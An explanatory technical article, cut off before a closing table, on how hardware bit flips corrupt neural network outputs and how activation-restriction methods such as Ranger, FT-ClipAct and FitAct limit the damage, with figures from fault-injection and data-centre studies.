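# Restricting Activations or Retraining: Two Ways to Protect Neural Networks from Hardware Faults

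## What do hardware faults do to a neural network?

A neural network computes its answer using many numbers set during training. A chip stores these numbers as bits, and a hardware fault, such as a particle strike or a worn-out circuit, can flip some of the bits or corrupt the arithmetic done on them. Many of these errors don't affect the answer, but some change it completely without causing a crash or a warning. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a simulated fault that changed the steering angle output by a self-driving car's network from 156.58 degrees to −46.47 degrees.

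### Layers, weights and activations

Most early experiments on this problem used image classifiers. These networks are chains of layers, each made of many neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), f(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative inputs with zero. The result, called the activation, is an input to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

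Each activation enters many sums in the next layer, so one wrong value spreads. ReLU limits some of the damage by setting wrong negative values to zero, but it passes on wrong positive values of any size. The predicted label depends only on which final score is highest. A fault changes the label only if it shifts the scores enough to change which one is highest, so large errors are more harmful than small ones.

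### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip designed to do these multiplications and additions in bulk. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated a typical small one. Separate memories hold its weights, biases and activations. The weights move from their memory into a systolic array, a grid of processing elements that each do one multiply-and-accumulate step. There they stay put while activations travel across the grid from left to right and partial sums travel down the columns. For column c, with activations a and weights w in rows r, the hardware computes

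y_c = b_c + Σ_r (a_r × w_r,c)

where b_c is the bias. Weights and activations are 8-bit integers, but their products soon outgrow 8 bits, so the sums sit in 32-bit registers. An accumulator for each column collects the partial sums when a layer is larger than the grid. A rounding stage then shifts the total to the right, which drops its lowest bits, and clips the result back into the 8-bit range. After that a lookup table applies ReLU or some other activation function.

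Jonckers and colleagues flipped one randomly chosen register bit at a random moment and compared the result with a fault-free run. In a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, a flip in the accumulator changed the answer in up to about 25% of cases, while flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever did. The accumulator is more vulnerable because its 32 bits allow much larger errors and because it holds its sum for many cycles, which leaves more time for a fault to occur. In LeNet, a small convolutional classifier, the highest rate was about 2.5% on the same digits but 30% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Even without faults, LeNet classified only 70.8% of those photographs correctly, compared with 98.6% of the digits, and a smaller error is enough to change a less confident prediction.

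Accelerators also contain control logic, the circuits that schedule work and route data. Chen and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it takes up a small share of the chip's area. But faults in a small area can still do a lot of damage, at least when the defects are lasting. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates and found that a control fault often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's compute blocks. A fault in an arithmetic unit usually corrupted much less, although arithmetic units have most of the faults because they fill most of the chip.

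### Transient and permanent faults, and how engineers count them

A transient fault is a temporary error. For example, a neutron strikes a circuit and flips a bit, but the next computation is correct. A permanent fault is a lasting defect caused by manufacturing or wear. It is usually modeled as a stuck-at fault, in which a wire or memory cell always reads 0 or always reads 1. In this model, the defect is present in every computation that uses the broken part, but it does no harm when the correct bit matches the stuck value. For example, a cell stuck at 1 can still store a 1 correctly, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall*.

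Real defects are less regular than those in the fault model. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters and replayed the computations that had gone wrong. Some devices produced a wrong result on every replay, others on as few as one in a hundred million. Only a quarter of the defects showed up in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year into service, which suggests ageing. Also at ByteDance, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU already known to be faulty. Only one run went wrong, so a permanent fault can look transient in a single run.

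Tung and colleagues follow an industry scheme that sorts the outcomes of a fault into four groups. The fault may be benign, with no effect on the output. The hardware may correct it. The hardware may detect it but be unable to correct it, which usually stops the job. The fourth outcome is silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong output with no crash or warning. Studies differ in what they mean by "output". Tung and colleagues count any wrong number in the final memory as SDC, whereas Chen and colleagues count a wrong answer from the network, such as a misclassified image. Many wrong numbers do not cause wrong answers, so SDC rates from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

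Most of the evidence comes from fault injection, the deliberate corruption of values in a simulation or a running system to measure the effect. Flipping bits in the software that runs the network takes the least computation. Jonckers and colleagues injected faults one level lower, in simulated registers. Tung and colleagues went lower still, to simulated gates, which took more than three million hours of simulation for 63 short test programs. Exposing a real chip to a particle beam matches real conditions more closely but reveals little about what happens inside the chip.

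Fault-injection studies usually report a bit error rate, the fraction of stored or processed bits that are flipped. A network with ten million 32-bit weights holds 320 million bits, so a rate of 10^-7 means 32 flipped bits on average. *FT-ClipAct* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2019) flipped random bits in the weight memory of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10. AlexNet scored 72.8% without faults and 51.16% on average at a rate of 5 × 10^-7, although researchers had once speculated that networks would easily tolerate such rates. Accuracy depends heavily on which bits flip, so results vary widely between runs. At a rate ten times lower, the worst of 50 runs scored 13.66%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels.

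### What one flipped bit does to a number

An 8-bit integer (INT8) ranges from −128 to 127. Flipping bit i, counted from zero at the low end, changes its value by 2^i. For example, 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping bit 6 gives 69, and flipping the top bit, which contributes −128 when set, gives −123. Networks that use INT8 multiply each integer by a scale to recover the real value. With a scale of 0.01, the stored 5 represents 0.05 and the corrupted −123 represents −1.23. That is a serious error for a single weight, but no flip can push the stored integer outside the 8-bit range.

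The 32-bit accumulator has no such protection. Flipping its bit 30 changes the sum by about 1.07 billion, more than 60,000 times the largest product of two 8-bit numbers. The rounding stage then clips the result, so the next layer receives an activation at one end of the 8-bit range.

BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in large models, behaves quite differently. It has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a number e from 0 to 255, and seven mantissa bits m. An ordinary value is

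x = (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

where 1.m is a binary fraction between 1 and 2. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, a proposal for error correction in GPU memory, work out what a flip does to each field. A sign flip turns x into −x, an error of 2|x|. A flip in the top mantissa bit adds or removes one half from 1.m, which is itself at least 1, so the error is at most half of |x|, and it halves again with each lower bit. A flip in exponent bit p changes e by 2^p and so multiplies x by 2^(2^p) or divides x by it. For the top exponent bit, p = 7, that factor is 2^128.

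The number 0.5 shows how uneven this is. It equals 2^-1, so e is 126, stored as 01111110, and the sign and mantissa bits are all zero.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Direction | New value | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Exponent bit 7 (top) | 0 to 1 | 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Exponent bit 6 | 1 to 0 | 2^-65, about 2.7 × 10^-20 | just under 0.5 |
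| Exponent bit 1 | 1 to 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Exponent bit 0 (lowest) | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 to 1 | 0.50390625 | about 0.004 |

Fifteen of the sixteen possible flips cause an error no larger than 1, but the remaining one produces a number far larger than the network's other values. A 1-to-0 flip in the exponent shrinks the value towards zero, so the error cannot exceed the original value, while a 0-to-1 flip at least doubles the value and has no useful upper limit. Every BF16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit. Trained weights cluster near zero, as Hoang and colleagues observe, so a flip in that bit of a typical weight is nearly always the harmful kind. For values between 1 and 2, flipping that bit fills the exponent with ones, which represents infinity or "not a number" (NaN) in BF16.

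Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the BF16 weights and activations of ResNet-50, a larger image classifier. Accuracy barely changed at bit-flip rates up to 10^-9. At 10^-8, some runs collapsed but most stayed reasonably accurate, and at 10^-7, most runs had close to zero accuracy. The language models they tested failed at even lower rates.

Tung and colleagues' results give reason for caution about experiments that flip one bit at a time with equal odds for each position. In their GPU simulation of permanent faults, about half of all corrupted values were zero, mostly because a control fault had stopped the computation and left the initial zeros in memory. Another 1.01% were infinity or NaN. Single-bit errors never made up more than 40% of the remaining bit flips, and the exponent bits flipped least often. These figures are for logic defects, measured on short arithmetic programs,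 so they are weak evidence about flips in stored weights. For logic faults, though, experiments with random single flips probably produce too many enormous values and too few zeros.

### How often errors reach running systems

Large memories have a built-in defence called an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits computed from the data so that the memory can detect or repair flipped bits when it reads the data back. The common version repairs any single flipped bit in a block and detects any two. GPU memories store 16 extra bits for every 256 bits of data, according to Ko and colleagues. Some physical defects corrupt more bits than the code can repair. For example, one failed driver circuit inside a memory chip can corrupt 32 neighbouring bits at once.

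Field data exist mainly for data centres, where accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies mounted beside the processor. Ko and colleagues compare two field studies. They report 0.07 errors per device per month for ordinary DDR4 server memory, citing *From Correctable Memory Errors to Uncorrectable Memory Errors* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study of ByteDance's servers. For HBM2, an older generation of HBM, they report 35 errors per device per month, about 500 times as many, based on Huawei data from Wu and colleagues.

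The original HBM2 data make that ratio look less alarming. Wu and colleagues logged 466 million correctable errors in 27 months on some 60,000 chips. With eight dies per chip, that is about 36 errors per die per month, so the "device" in the comparison seems to be a single die. But all those errors came from 808 chips, under 1.4% of the total, and from fewer than 11,000 memory cells. A bad cell is counted again each time the system reads it and finds the error. The figure of 35 therefore measures how often systems read a small number of broken cells, and it would be a mistake to use it in an experiment as a rate of random flips across all memory.

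Errors that ECC cannot correct are much rarer. Wu and colleagues recorded 3,334 that occurred during operation and needed immediate action, on 229 chips. Gu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Cordial*, found such errors in 421 of more than 80,000 HBM stacks in clusters that train AI models. Over 95% of the affected memory rows had shown no earlier error, so there was little warning.

Hardware faults that are rare on a single GPU become frequent on a large cluster. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Ko and colleagues report that uncorrectable errors in HBM3, a later generation of high-bandwidth memory, caused 72 of the interruptions, or one every 18 hours across 16,384 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma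 and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, where HBM3 was the leading cause of interruptions, with 155 cases, or 22.9%.

Faults that interrupt training are easier to notice than those that silently corrupt it. The same Meta job suffered 37 interruptions from numerical trouble or silent corruption, which engineers traced to only seven host machines, sometimes after days of work. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped above ten million. Lei and colleagues ran an online detector during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and caught 18 silent incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, all caused by permanent faults. That rate equals one incident every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Most of the incidents did not trigger the training software's checks for infinity and NaN.

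ECC did not help because it protects stored bits, and the faults were in the circuits that compute. Zheng and colleagues report that ECC-protected memory was not the source of the silent errors they studied. Older experiments that flipped random bits in weight memory, such as those by Hoang and colleagues, therefore simulate a chip without ECC memory fairly well. They are much less representative of a modern data-centre GPU, where silent errors come mainly from worn or defective logic.

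Engineers can catch such errors by running every computation twice, or correct them by running it three times, but few can afford to double or triple their hardware. Activation restriction is cheaper. It leaves the trained weights unchanged and limits or replaces activations outside a set range while the network runs. Fault-aware training instead changes the weights by training or retraining the network with hardware faults simulated or taken into account, so that its outputs stay correct when faults occur.

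## How does limiting activations stop a fault from changing the answer?

Restricting activations shrinks the error enough for the rest of the network to produce the right answer or something close to it, even though the corrupted number isn't restored. In the steering example from Chen and colleagues, restriction brought the faulty angle back to 156.91 degrees, which is within half a degree of the correct value and safe to drive on.

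Chen and colleagues released their method, Ranger, in 2020 and presented it at a conference on dependable computing in 2021. They report that Intel has since built it into OpenVINO, its toolkit for running trained networks. Ranger targets transient faults in the circuits that compute. It assumes that a fault can cause a large deviation at the output only if it causes a large one where it occurs, and that networks tolerate small deviations.

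### Why a harmful fault is usually a large one

Monotonicity links the size of an error to its effect. A function is monotone if its output never falls as its input rises, or never rises as its input rises. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), an earlier fault-injection paper from the same group, checked the common operations of neural networks one at a time. If a fault adds a deviation d to a value, multiplying by a weight w turns the deviation into d × w, so a larger d causes a larger error in the result. Convolutions and matrix multiplications are sums of such products. ReLU is monotone, and so is pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their maximum or average. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, reduces after training to wx + b with fixed w and b. Softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities, has slope f(1 − f) with respect to a label's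 own score. This slope is always positive because the probability f lies between 0 and 1.

If the whole chain from the fault to the output is monotone, then for two deviations x and y at the same place

|E(x)| ≥ |E(y)| whenever x > y > 0 or x < y < 0

where E(x) is the change that a deviation x causes at the output. Real networks only approximate this, because an error reaches the output along several paths and the paths can cancel. *BinFI* gives the example

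E(x) = 2 · max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

A deviation of 2 gives 2 − 2 = 0, so it disappears, while a deviation of 0.5 gives −0.5. Residual blocks, which add a layer's input back to its output, create paths of this kind. Some operations aren't monotone, such as the activation function Swish and local response normalisation, an older way of scaling activations relative to their neighbours.

The approximation still worked well in practice. The BinFI tool runs a binary search over the bits of each value to find where harmless flips end and harmful ones begin. This search only works if harm grows with the size of the flip. On four networks for driving tasks, BinFI found 99.56% of the harmful bits identified by an exhaustive search, and 99.63% of the bits it flagged were harmful. On a version of AlexNet with local response normalisation, only 76.4% of the flagged bits were harmful.

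Weng, Meza and colleagues (*PrioriFI*, 2025) later found many exceptions to monotonicity in three small networks for edge devices. In these cases, flipping a higher bit of a parameter did less harm than flipping a lower one. On a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means that exceptions are as common as cases that fit the rule, the networks scored 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40. They attribute the exceptions to later operations, such as ReLU, that mask the error.

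Range restriction requires harmful faults to be large, but some large faults can be harmless. For example, a flip that makes a value hugely negative just before a ReLU breaks the rule about bit positions but does no damage. The exceptions that would make Ranger less effective are small deviations with serious effects.

Bit position is only a rough guide to the size of the corrupted value. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) injected 65,536 faults per bit position into one layer of a small image classifier. Flipping the same bit caused a steep loss of accuracy for some original values and almost none for others. Ranger avoids this problem by comparing the corrupted value itself with a bound.

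Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the assumption more directly. They flipped one random bit per image in the 32-bit floating-point weights or activations of the image classifiers ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, and recorded whether any activation left its normal range. The assumption almost always held for these single flips. Between 98.9% and 100% of the silent errors came with at least one out-of-range activation, depending on the network and the type of fault, and none came from a flip in the mantissa.

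The tolerance for small errors varies more. A classifier gives the same answer as long as the same label scores highest, but a network that outputs a steering angle has no such margin. In the exhaustive tests in *BinFI*, 18% of the possible bit flips in a traffic-sign classifier changed the label, while in Dave, a steering network from Nvidia, 53% moved the angle by more than 5 degrees and 41% by more than 60.

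### How Ranger chooses its bounds

Before deployment, an engineer runs the trained network on a random 20% of its training data, without injecting any faults, and records the largest value that each activation function produces. That maximum becomes the layer's upper bound. For ReLU the lower bound is zero. Functions such as tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, have bounds already and need no profiling. From then on, each activation x in the layer becomes

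min(max(x, low), up)

so a value inside the bounds passes unchanged and a value outside them moves to the nearest bound. The extra comparisons add little computation. Other methods set a separate bound for each neuron or replace the bad value with zero, but Ranger clamps and uses one pair of bounds per layer.

A sample of the training data can miss the largest value that a new image will produce, but Chen and colleagues found that this rarely matters. For VGG16, an image classifier with 13 activation layers, the recorded maxima levelled off well before the end of a sample of 186,056 images. In fault-free runs, only 5 of 50,000 unseen images produced a value above a bound. Even then, the clamp only lowers the value to the largest one seen in profiling, which is a mild change. None of the eight networks they tested lost accuracy, and one, SqueezeNet, gained 0.004 percentage points.

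### Why the bound has to extend beyond the activation function

A fault can also strike between two activation functions, and then the next clamp may come too late. Chen and colleagues show this with a short piece of a network:

y = ReLU₂(Conv(MaxPool(ReLU₁(x))))

Profiling set the upper bound at 10 for ReLU₁ and 1000 for ReLU₂. The input is x = [1, 2], so the pooling step outputs 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, the convolution has n kernels that each copy their input, so the correct y is a list of n twos. A fault in the pooling step then adds 1024 to its output, changing it from 2 to 1026.

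ReLU₁ has already run, so its clamp can't help. The convolution copies 1026 into all n outputs, and the clamp on ReLU₂ lowers each of them to 1000. That value is normal for the second layer but 500 times too large for this input. If the bound of 10 also applies to the pooling step, the clamp there lowers 1026 to 10 before the convolution copies it.

| Protection | Output of pooling | Each value in y | Error in each value |
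|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1026 | 1026 | 1024 |
| Clamp on the two ReLUs only | 1026 | 1000 | 998 |
| Bound of ReLU₁ extended to pooling | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The result is still five times too large, but an error of 8 is much less likely to change the final label than an error of 998.

Reusing the bound is safe because pooling can't create a larger value than it receives. The maximum of several numbers that are at most 10 is at most 10, and so is their average. Reshaping only rearranges the numbers. An extended clamp therefore never changes a fault-free value that passed through the activation function's clamp. A convolution, however, multiplies by weights and adds, so its output can exceed 10 even without a fault, and an error that arises there can't be clamped until the next activation function.

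Ranger applies these rules in one pass through the network:

1. If an operation is an activation function, clamp its output to the profiled bounds.
2. If the next operation is max-pooling, average-pooling or a reshape, clamp its output to the same bounds.
3. If the next operation is a concatenation, which joins the outputs of two layers, clamp the result to the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds.

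The rule for concatenation is looser than the others. If the two layers have upper bounds of 10 and 25, a faulty value from the first layer can reach 25 without triggering the clamp.

Limiting values only at the activation functions can miss faults in the operations between them. Other researchers had proposed replacing ReLU with tanh, which limits every activation to between −1 and 1. Chen and colleagues tried this on five networks, and it removed only about 32% of the silent errors on average. Networks that already used tanh gained nothing and still had silent errors, because faults struck after the tanh. Ranger reduced the errors in those networks considerably.

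The list of operations suits convolutional networks, where activation functions appear every few steps, but it misses parts of a transformer. Transformers are built around attention blocks, which combine information from the whole input and consist mostly of large linear layers. In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) flipped single bits in DINO-DETR, a transformer that detects objects in images. Some flips made it report objects that weren't there, and bounding the activation functions removed only some of these false detections. Clamping the softmax in the attention block in the same way would reduce the network's accuracy.

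Syed and colleagues therefore profiled the linear layers inside the attention blocks as well and gave them their own bounds. Faults in activations then changed the detections in almost no images, and faults in weights changed them in less than about 3%. Their main version replaces out-of-bounds values with zero, but a version that clamps them did about equally well on DINO-DETR. For that network, at least, where the bounds were placed seems to have mattered more than the replacement value. Lite-DETR, a related detector, needed a mixture of zeroing and clamping, which cut faulty detections from 4.5% to 0.5% for faults in activations.

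### Results on eight networks

Chen and colleagues tested Ranger on six image classifiers and two steering networks, Dave and a model from Comma.ai. For each network, they chose ten inputs that it handled correctly without faults. They made 5,000 fault injections for each network, or 3,000 for the three classifiers that use ImageNet, a large photo collection. Each injection flipped one random bit in the output of a random operation, with values stored in a 32-bit fixed-point format. They left out the last layer because its values feed directly into the answer and a clamp there doesn't help.

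For the steering networks, a fault counted as an SDC if the steering angle was off by more than a threshold. The rates below are averages over thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees. One further experiment used several bit flips at once, and another used a 16-bit format.

| Experiment | SDC rate without Ranger | SDC rate with Ranger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers, one flip | 14.92% | 0.44% | 34 times |
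| Comma steering network, one flip | 24.98% | 0.49% | about 50 times |
| Dave steering network, one flip | 20.42% | 7.35% | 2.8 times |
| Two classifiers, two to five flips | 47.55% | 0.87% | 55 times |
| Both steering networks, two to five flips | 58.38% | 6.97% | 8.4 times |
| All eight networks, one flip, 16-bit format | 15.11% | 0.93% | 16 times |

The paper also gives a pooled result for the steering networks, a fall from 23.76% to 2.49%, but its separate figures for the two models average 22.70% without Ranger and 3.92% with it. The pooled result probably combines the wrong pair, because 23.76% is exactly the average of the figures for Comma and a retrained version of Dave. The separate figures are the ones to cite, and they also show that Ranger worked far better on one steering network than on the other.

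Chen and colleagues attribute Dave's weak result to its last step, an arctangent that produces the angle in radians. Small errors before that step become large errors in the angle. For example, if the input to the arctangent should be 0 but a leftover error makes it 0.5, the angle changes by about 27 degrees. Comma outputs degrees directly, so the same error of 0.5 changes its angle by half a degree.

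In runs with several flips, each flip hit an independent, randomly chosen value. The protected classifiers did about as well with five flips as with two, because the clamp acts on every out-of-range value. In the protected steering networks, the SDC rate rose with each extra flip, because every clamped value still carries some error, and these errors add up in the steering angle even when they wouldn't change a classifier's answer.

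These percentages depend heavily on the number format. Fixed-point formats give many bits a large place value, so many different flips do harm. In the floating-point tests by Geissler and colleagues, only 1.3 to 2.4% of random flips caused a silent error even without protection. For faults in weights, nearly all of those errors came from the top exponent bit, which is one of 32 bits and accounts for about 3% of the possible flips. A fifty-fold reduction measured in fixed point is therefore weak evidence of how many errors Ranger would prevent in a floating-point network.

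How well clamping works also depends on where the fault occurs. Chen and colleagues assumed that ECC protects the stored weights, and injected faults only into computed values. Geissler and colleagues tested Ranger's clamp on both kinds of fault. It worked very well for faults in activations, except in AlexNet, but much less well for faults in weights. A convolution reuses each weight across the whole image, so one faulty weight corrupts many activations. The clamp can leave all of them at the upper bound, which may act as a strong signal in the next layer.

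Chen and colleagues didn't test 8-bit formats, but they expected Ranger to work on them too. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) found almost no benefit, though under quite different conditions. They corrupted the stored INT8 weights of small networks that predict a number, such as a house price or the remaining life of a jet engine, and added up the extra prediction error over a wide range of fault rates. With Ranger, the total averaged between 0.99 and 1.01 times the total without protection.

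A likely reason is that a flipped INT8 weight can't leave the 8-bit range, so the activations it produces seldom exceed a bound set at the largest normal value, and the clamp leaves them unchanged. These networks also need exact magnitudes, so moderate errors harm their output. The result doesn't show how Ranger would perform on an 8-bit classifier with faults in its 32-bit accumulators, where much larger errors are possible.

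### Tighter bounds and fault-free accuracy

A bound set at the largest normal value misses any error that leaves the activation below it. If most activations in a layer are near 2 and the bound is 10, a fault can raise a typical value by as much as 8 without triggering the clamp. Lowering the bound catches more of these errors, but it also clips correct activations when there is no fault.

Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off on Dave. They first retrained the network to output degrees instead of radians. With Ranger in place, this reduced the share of faults that moved the angle by more than 120 degrees from 4.01% to 2.23%. Then they lowered the bounds from the maximum to the 99.9th, 99th and 98th percentile of the activations recorded in profiling. The table shows the retrained network's error without faults. Root-mean-square error gives more weight to large mistakes because it squares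 each frame's error before averaging.

| Upper bound | Average error per frame (degrees) | Root-mean-square error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2.651 | 6.069 |
| Maximum | 2.651 | 6.069 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2.883 | 8.572 |
| 99th percentile | 4.077 | 12.370 |
| 98th percentile | 4.884 | 13.940 |

Moving to the 99.9th percentile cut the rate of errors above 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%. Averaged over the four thresholds, the SDC rate was 2.9%, compared with 22.54% for the retrained network without protection.

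Chen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy at this setting as marginal. That is fair for the average error, which rose by 9%, but the root-mean-square error rose by 41%. This suggests that most frames barely changed while a few became much worse. A percentile bound could easily have that effect. In a layer with 10,000 activations, a bound at the 99.9th percentile restricts about ten per frame on average, and more in frames with unusually strong activations.

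The tighter bound is a questionable choice for a car, because it helps only when a fault occurs but makes steering less accurate on every frame. If a fault struck one frame in a million, the tighter bound would prevent about two errors above 120 degrees in every hundred million frames. It makes more sense where faults are frequent, for example under strong radiation, or where the network has accuracy to spare.

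## How is a faulty activation recognised, and what replaces it?

Ranger treats an activation as faulty if it exceeds the largest value recorded in profiling, and lowers it to that value. Other methods use tighter bounds, replace the faulty value with something other than the bound, or raise an alarm so that the system can run the network again. A tight bound catches more faults but also changes more correct activations, and how much harm that does depends on the replacement value.

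### Zeroing with a tuned threshold

FT-ClipAct, which Hoang and colleagues proposed a few months before Ranger, replaces ReLU with

f(x) = x if 0 ≤ x ≤ T, otherwise 0

where T is the layer's threshold. If T is 10, an activation of 12 becomes 0, whereas Ranger would make it 10. The idea comes from pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Networks cope well with both, so losing a few activations should do little harm.

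Hoang and colleagues profile the network on part of the validation data and use the largest normal activation in each layer as its starting threshold. They then tune the thresholds one layer at a time. To judge a candidate threshold, they flip random bits in the weights at several fault rates, measure the accuracy at each rate and compute the area under the curve of accuracy against fault rate (AUC). They scale both axes so that a network with 100% accuracy at every rate scores 1. For example, if accuracy is 80% without faults, 60% at half the maximum rate and 20% at the maximum, the area is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55.

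In AlexNet, lowering a layer's threshold from the largest normal activation first raised the AUC, because the network blocked more faulty values. Below a certain point the AUC fell steeply, because the threshold was removing too many correct ones. The curve always had a single peak, and the peak always lay below the largest normal activation. A simple search can therefore find it:

1. Take the interval from 0 to the largest normal activation and divide it into three equal parts.
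2. Compute the AUC with the threshold at each of the four boundaries.
3. Keep the parts that touch the best boundary and discard the rest.
4. Divide the remaining interval into three and repeat, until the scores barely differ or the search reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose the largest normal activation is 9. The first boundaries are 0, 3, 6 and 9. If 3 scores best, the search continues between 0 and 6, with boundaries at 0, 2, 4 and 6. If 4 then scores best, it continues between 2 and 6.

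The AUC measures accuracy across the whole range of fault rates, and fault-free accuracy is only one point on the curve. The search can therefore select a threshold that slightly lowers accuracy in normal use but raises it at high fault rates. The best threshold also depends on the range of fault rates an engineer chooses to test, so a chip that rarely has faults needs a different range from one in a satellite.

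When bits in weight memory flipped at a rate of 5 × 10^-7, the tuned thresholds raised AlexNet's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.16% to 69.36%, close to its fault-free 72.8%. VGG-16 gained 69.49 percentage points at the same rate. Its fault-free accuracy is 82.8%, so without protection it can't have scored much above 13%. At 5 × 10^-8, the unprotected AlexNet did little better than guessing in its worst run, while the protected version stayed close to its fault-free accuracy in all 50 runs.

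### A separate bound for each neuron

One bound per layer is too loose for most neurons. In *FitAct*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021) recorded the largest output of every neuron in the second layer of VGG16 and found that these maxima varied widely. A shared bound has to let through the normal output of the most active neuron. If that bound is 10, a fault can raise the output of a neuron that normally stays below 1 to almost 10 without being detected. Lowering the bound would catch this error but also remove correct outputs from the most active neurons.

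FitAct gives each neuron i its own bound, λ_i, and sets larger values to zero. A network has too many neurons for a search like the one in FT-ClipAct, so FitAct learns the bounds by gradient descent, the method that normally trains the weights. Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in λ_i would change the network's error. With a hard cut-off, a small change usually has no effect, because the activation stays on the same side of the bound. Ghavami and colleagues therefore use a smooth function, which they call FitReLU and print as

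f(x) = max(0, x − x / (1 + e^(k(x − λ_i))))

where k controls how steep the transition is. If k is positive, this formula does the reverse of what they intend. Well below the bound, the exponential is close to 0, so the fraction is close to x and the result is close to 0. Well above the bound, the fraction vanishes and x passes unchanged. A negative k gives the intended behaviour, as this example with λ_i = 5 shows:

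| Activation x | Result with k = 4 | Result with k = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 | about 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 10 | about 0 |

Ghavami and colleagues chose k by experiment and don't give its sign. Their network could hardly have worked with the reversed function, so the printed formula probably contains a sign error that isn't in their code. A positive k works in max(0, x / (1 + e^(k(x − λ_i)))), which is equivalent to the printed formula with a negative k. Even the intended version isn't a pure restriction, because it halves an activation exactly at its bound and reduces those just below it.

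Training takes place in two stages. The first trains the weights and biases as usual, with ordinary ReLU. The second freezes them, sets each bound to the neuron's largest output on the training data, and then adjusts only the bounds to minimise

L + (ζ/N) × Σ λ_i²

where L is the ordinary classification loss, N is the number of neurons and ζ sets the penalty on large bounds. The penalty pushes every bound down, while L pushes back when a lower bound starts to harm accuracy. An engineer also sets a limit on the accuracy that the network may lose. This stage involves no simulated faults and leaves the weights alone, so FitAct is a form of activation restriction even though it needs training data.

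Ghavami and colleagues tested the result by flipping random bits in the stored parameters, including the new bounds. They used a 32-bit fixed-point format and compared FitAct with Ranger and FT-ClipAct. At a fault rate of 3 × 10^-6, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Network | No faults | FitAct | FT-ClipAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.57% | 90.28% | 61.63% |
| ResNet50 | 95.03% | 84.81% | 52.47% |

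Ranger gave almost no protection at this rate, and on VGG16 its accuracy already fell sharply above 10^-7.

They probably tested Ranger with its correct rule, which clamps large values, but this isn't entirely clear. Their general formula for methods with one bound per layer sets large values to zero, and they apply it to Ranger. However, they later attribute Ranger's poor results to the large positive bound that it puts in place of a faulty value, which is what clamping does. The faults were in stored weights, which Chen and colleagues assumed ECC would protect. The comparison therefore shows that clamping works badly when many weights are faulty, but it is little evidence of how Ranger performs against the faults it was designed for.

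The figures for FT-ClipAct may be too low. Ghavami and colleagues describe its threshold as the largest activation in the layer, but Hoang and colleagues use that value only as the starting point of their search for a threshold. If the comparison left out this search, part of FitAct's lead comes from tuning rather than from having a bound for each neuron.

### Other replacement values

Geissler and colleagues kept Ranger's bounds and varied the replacement value. Besides clamping and zeroing, they tested three rules that try to reconstruct the lost information. These rules work on feature maps, the two-dimensional grids of activations that a convolutional layer produces, one per filter.

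Their rescaling rule shrinks out-of-range values so that the largest value in the map equals the bound and the others keep their relative sizes. The averaging rule inserts the average of the values at the same position in the layer's healthy feature maps, meaning those with no out-of-range values. If no map is healthy, it inserts zero.

The third rule, Backflip, estimates the original value from the size of the error. In 32-bit floating point, as in BF16, only a flip of the top exponent bit can multiply a value by more than 2^64. An activation more than 2^64 times the bound must therefore come from a flip of that bit, so the original was below 2, and Backflip sets the activation to 0. It replaces a value between twice the bound and 2^64 times the bound with 2. A value above the bound but less than twice the bound may have been close to the bound before the flip, so Backflip clamps it to the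 bound.

The table shows the results of applying the five rules to three faulty values in a layer with bounds of 0 and 10. In each example, the faulty value is the largest in its feature map and the smallest value is 0.

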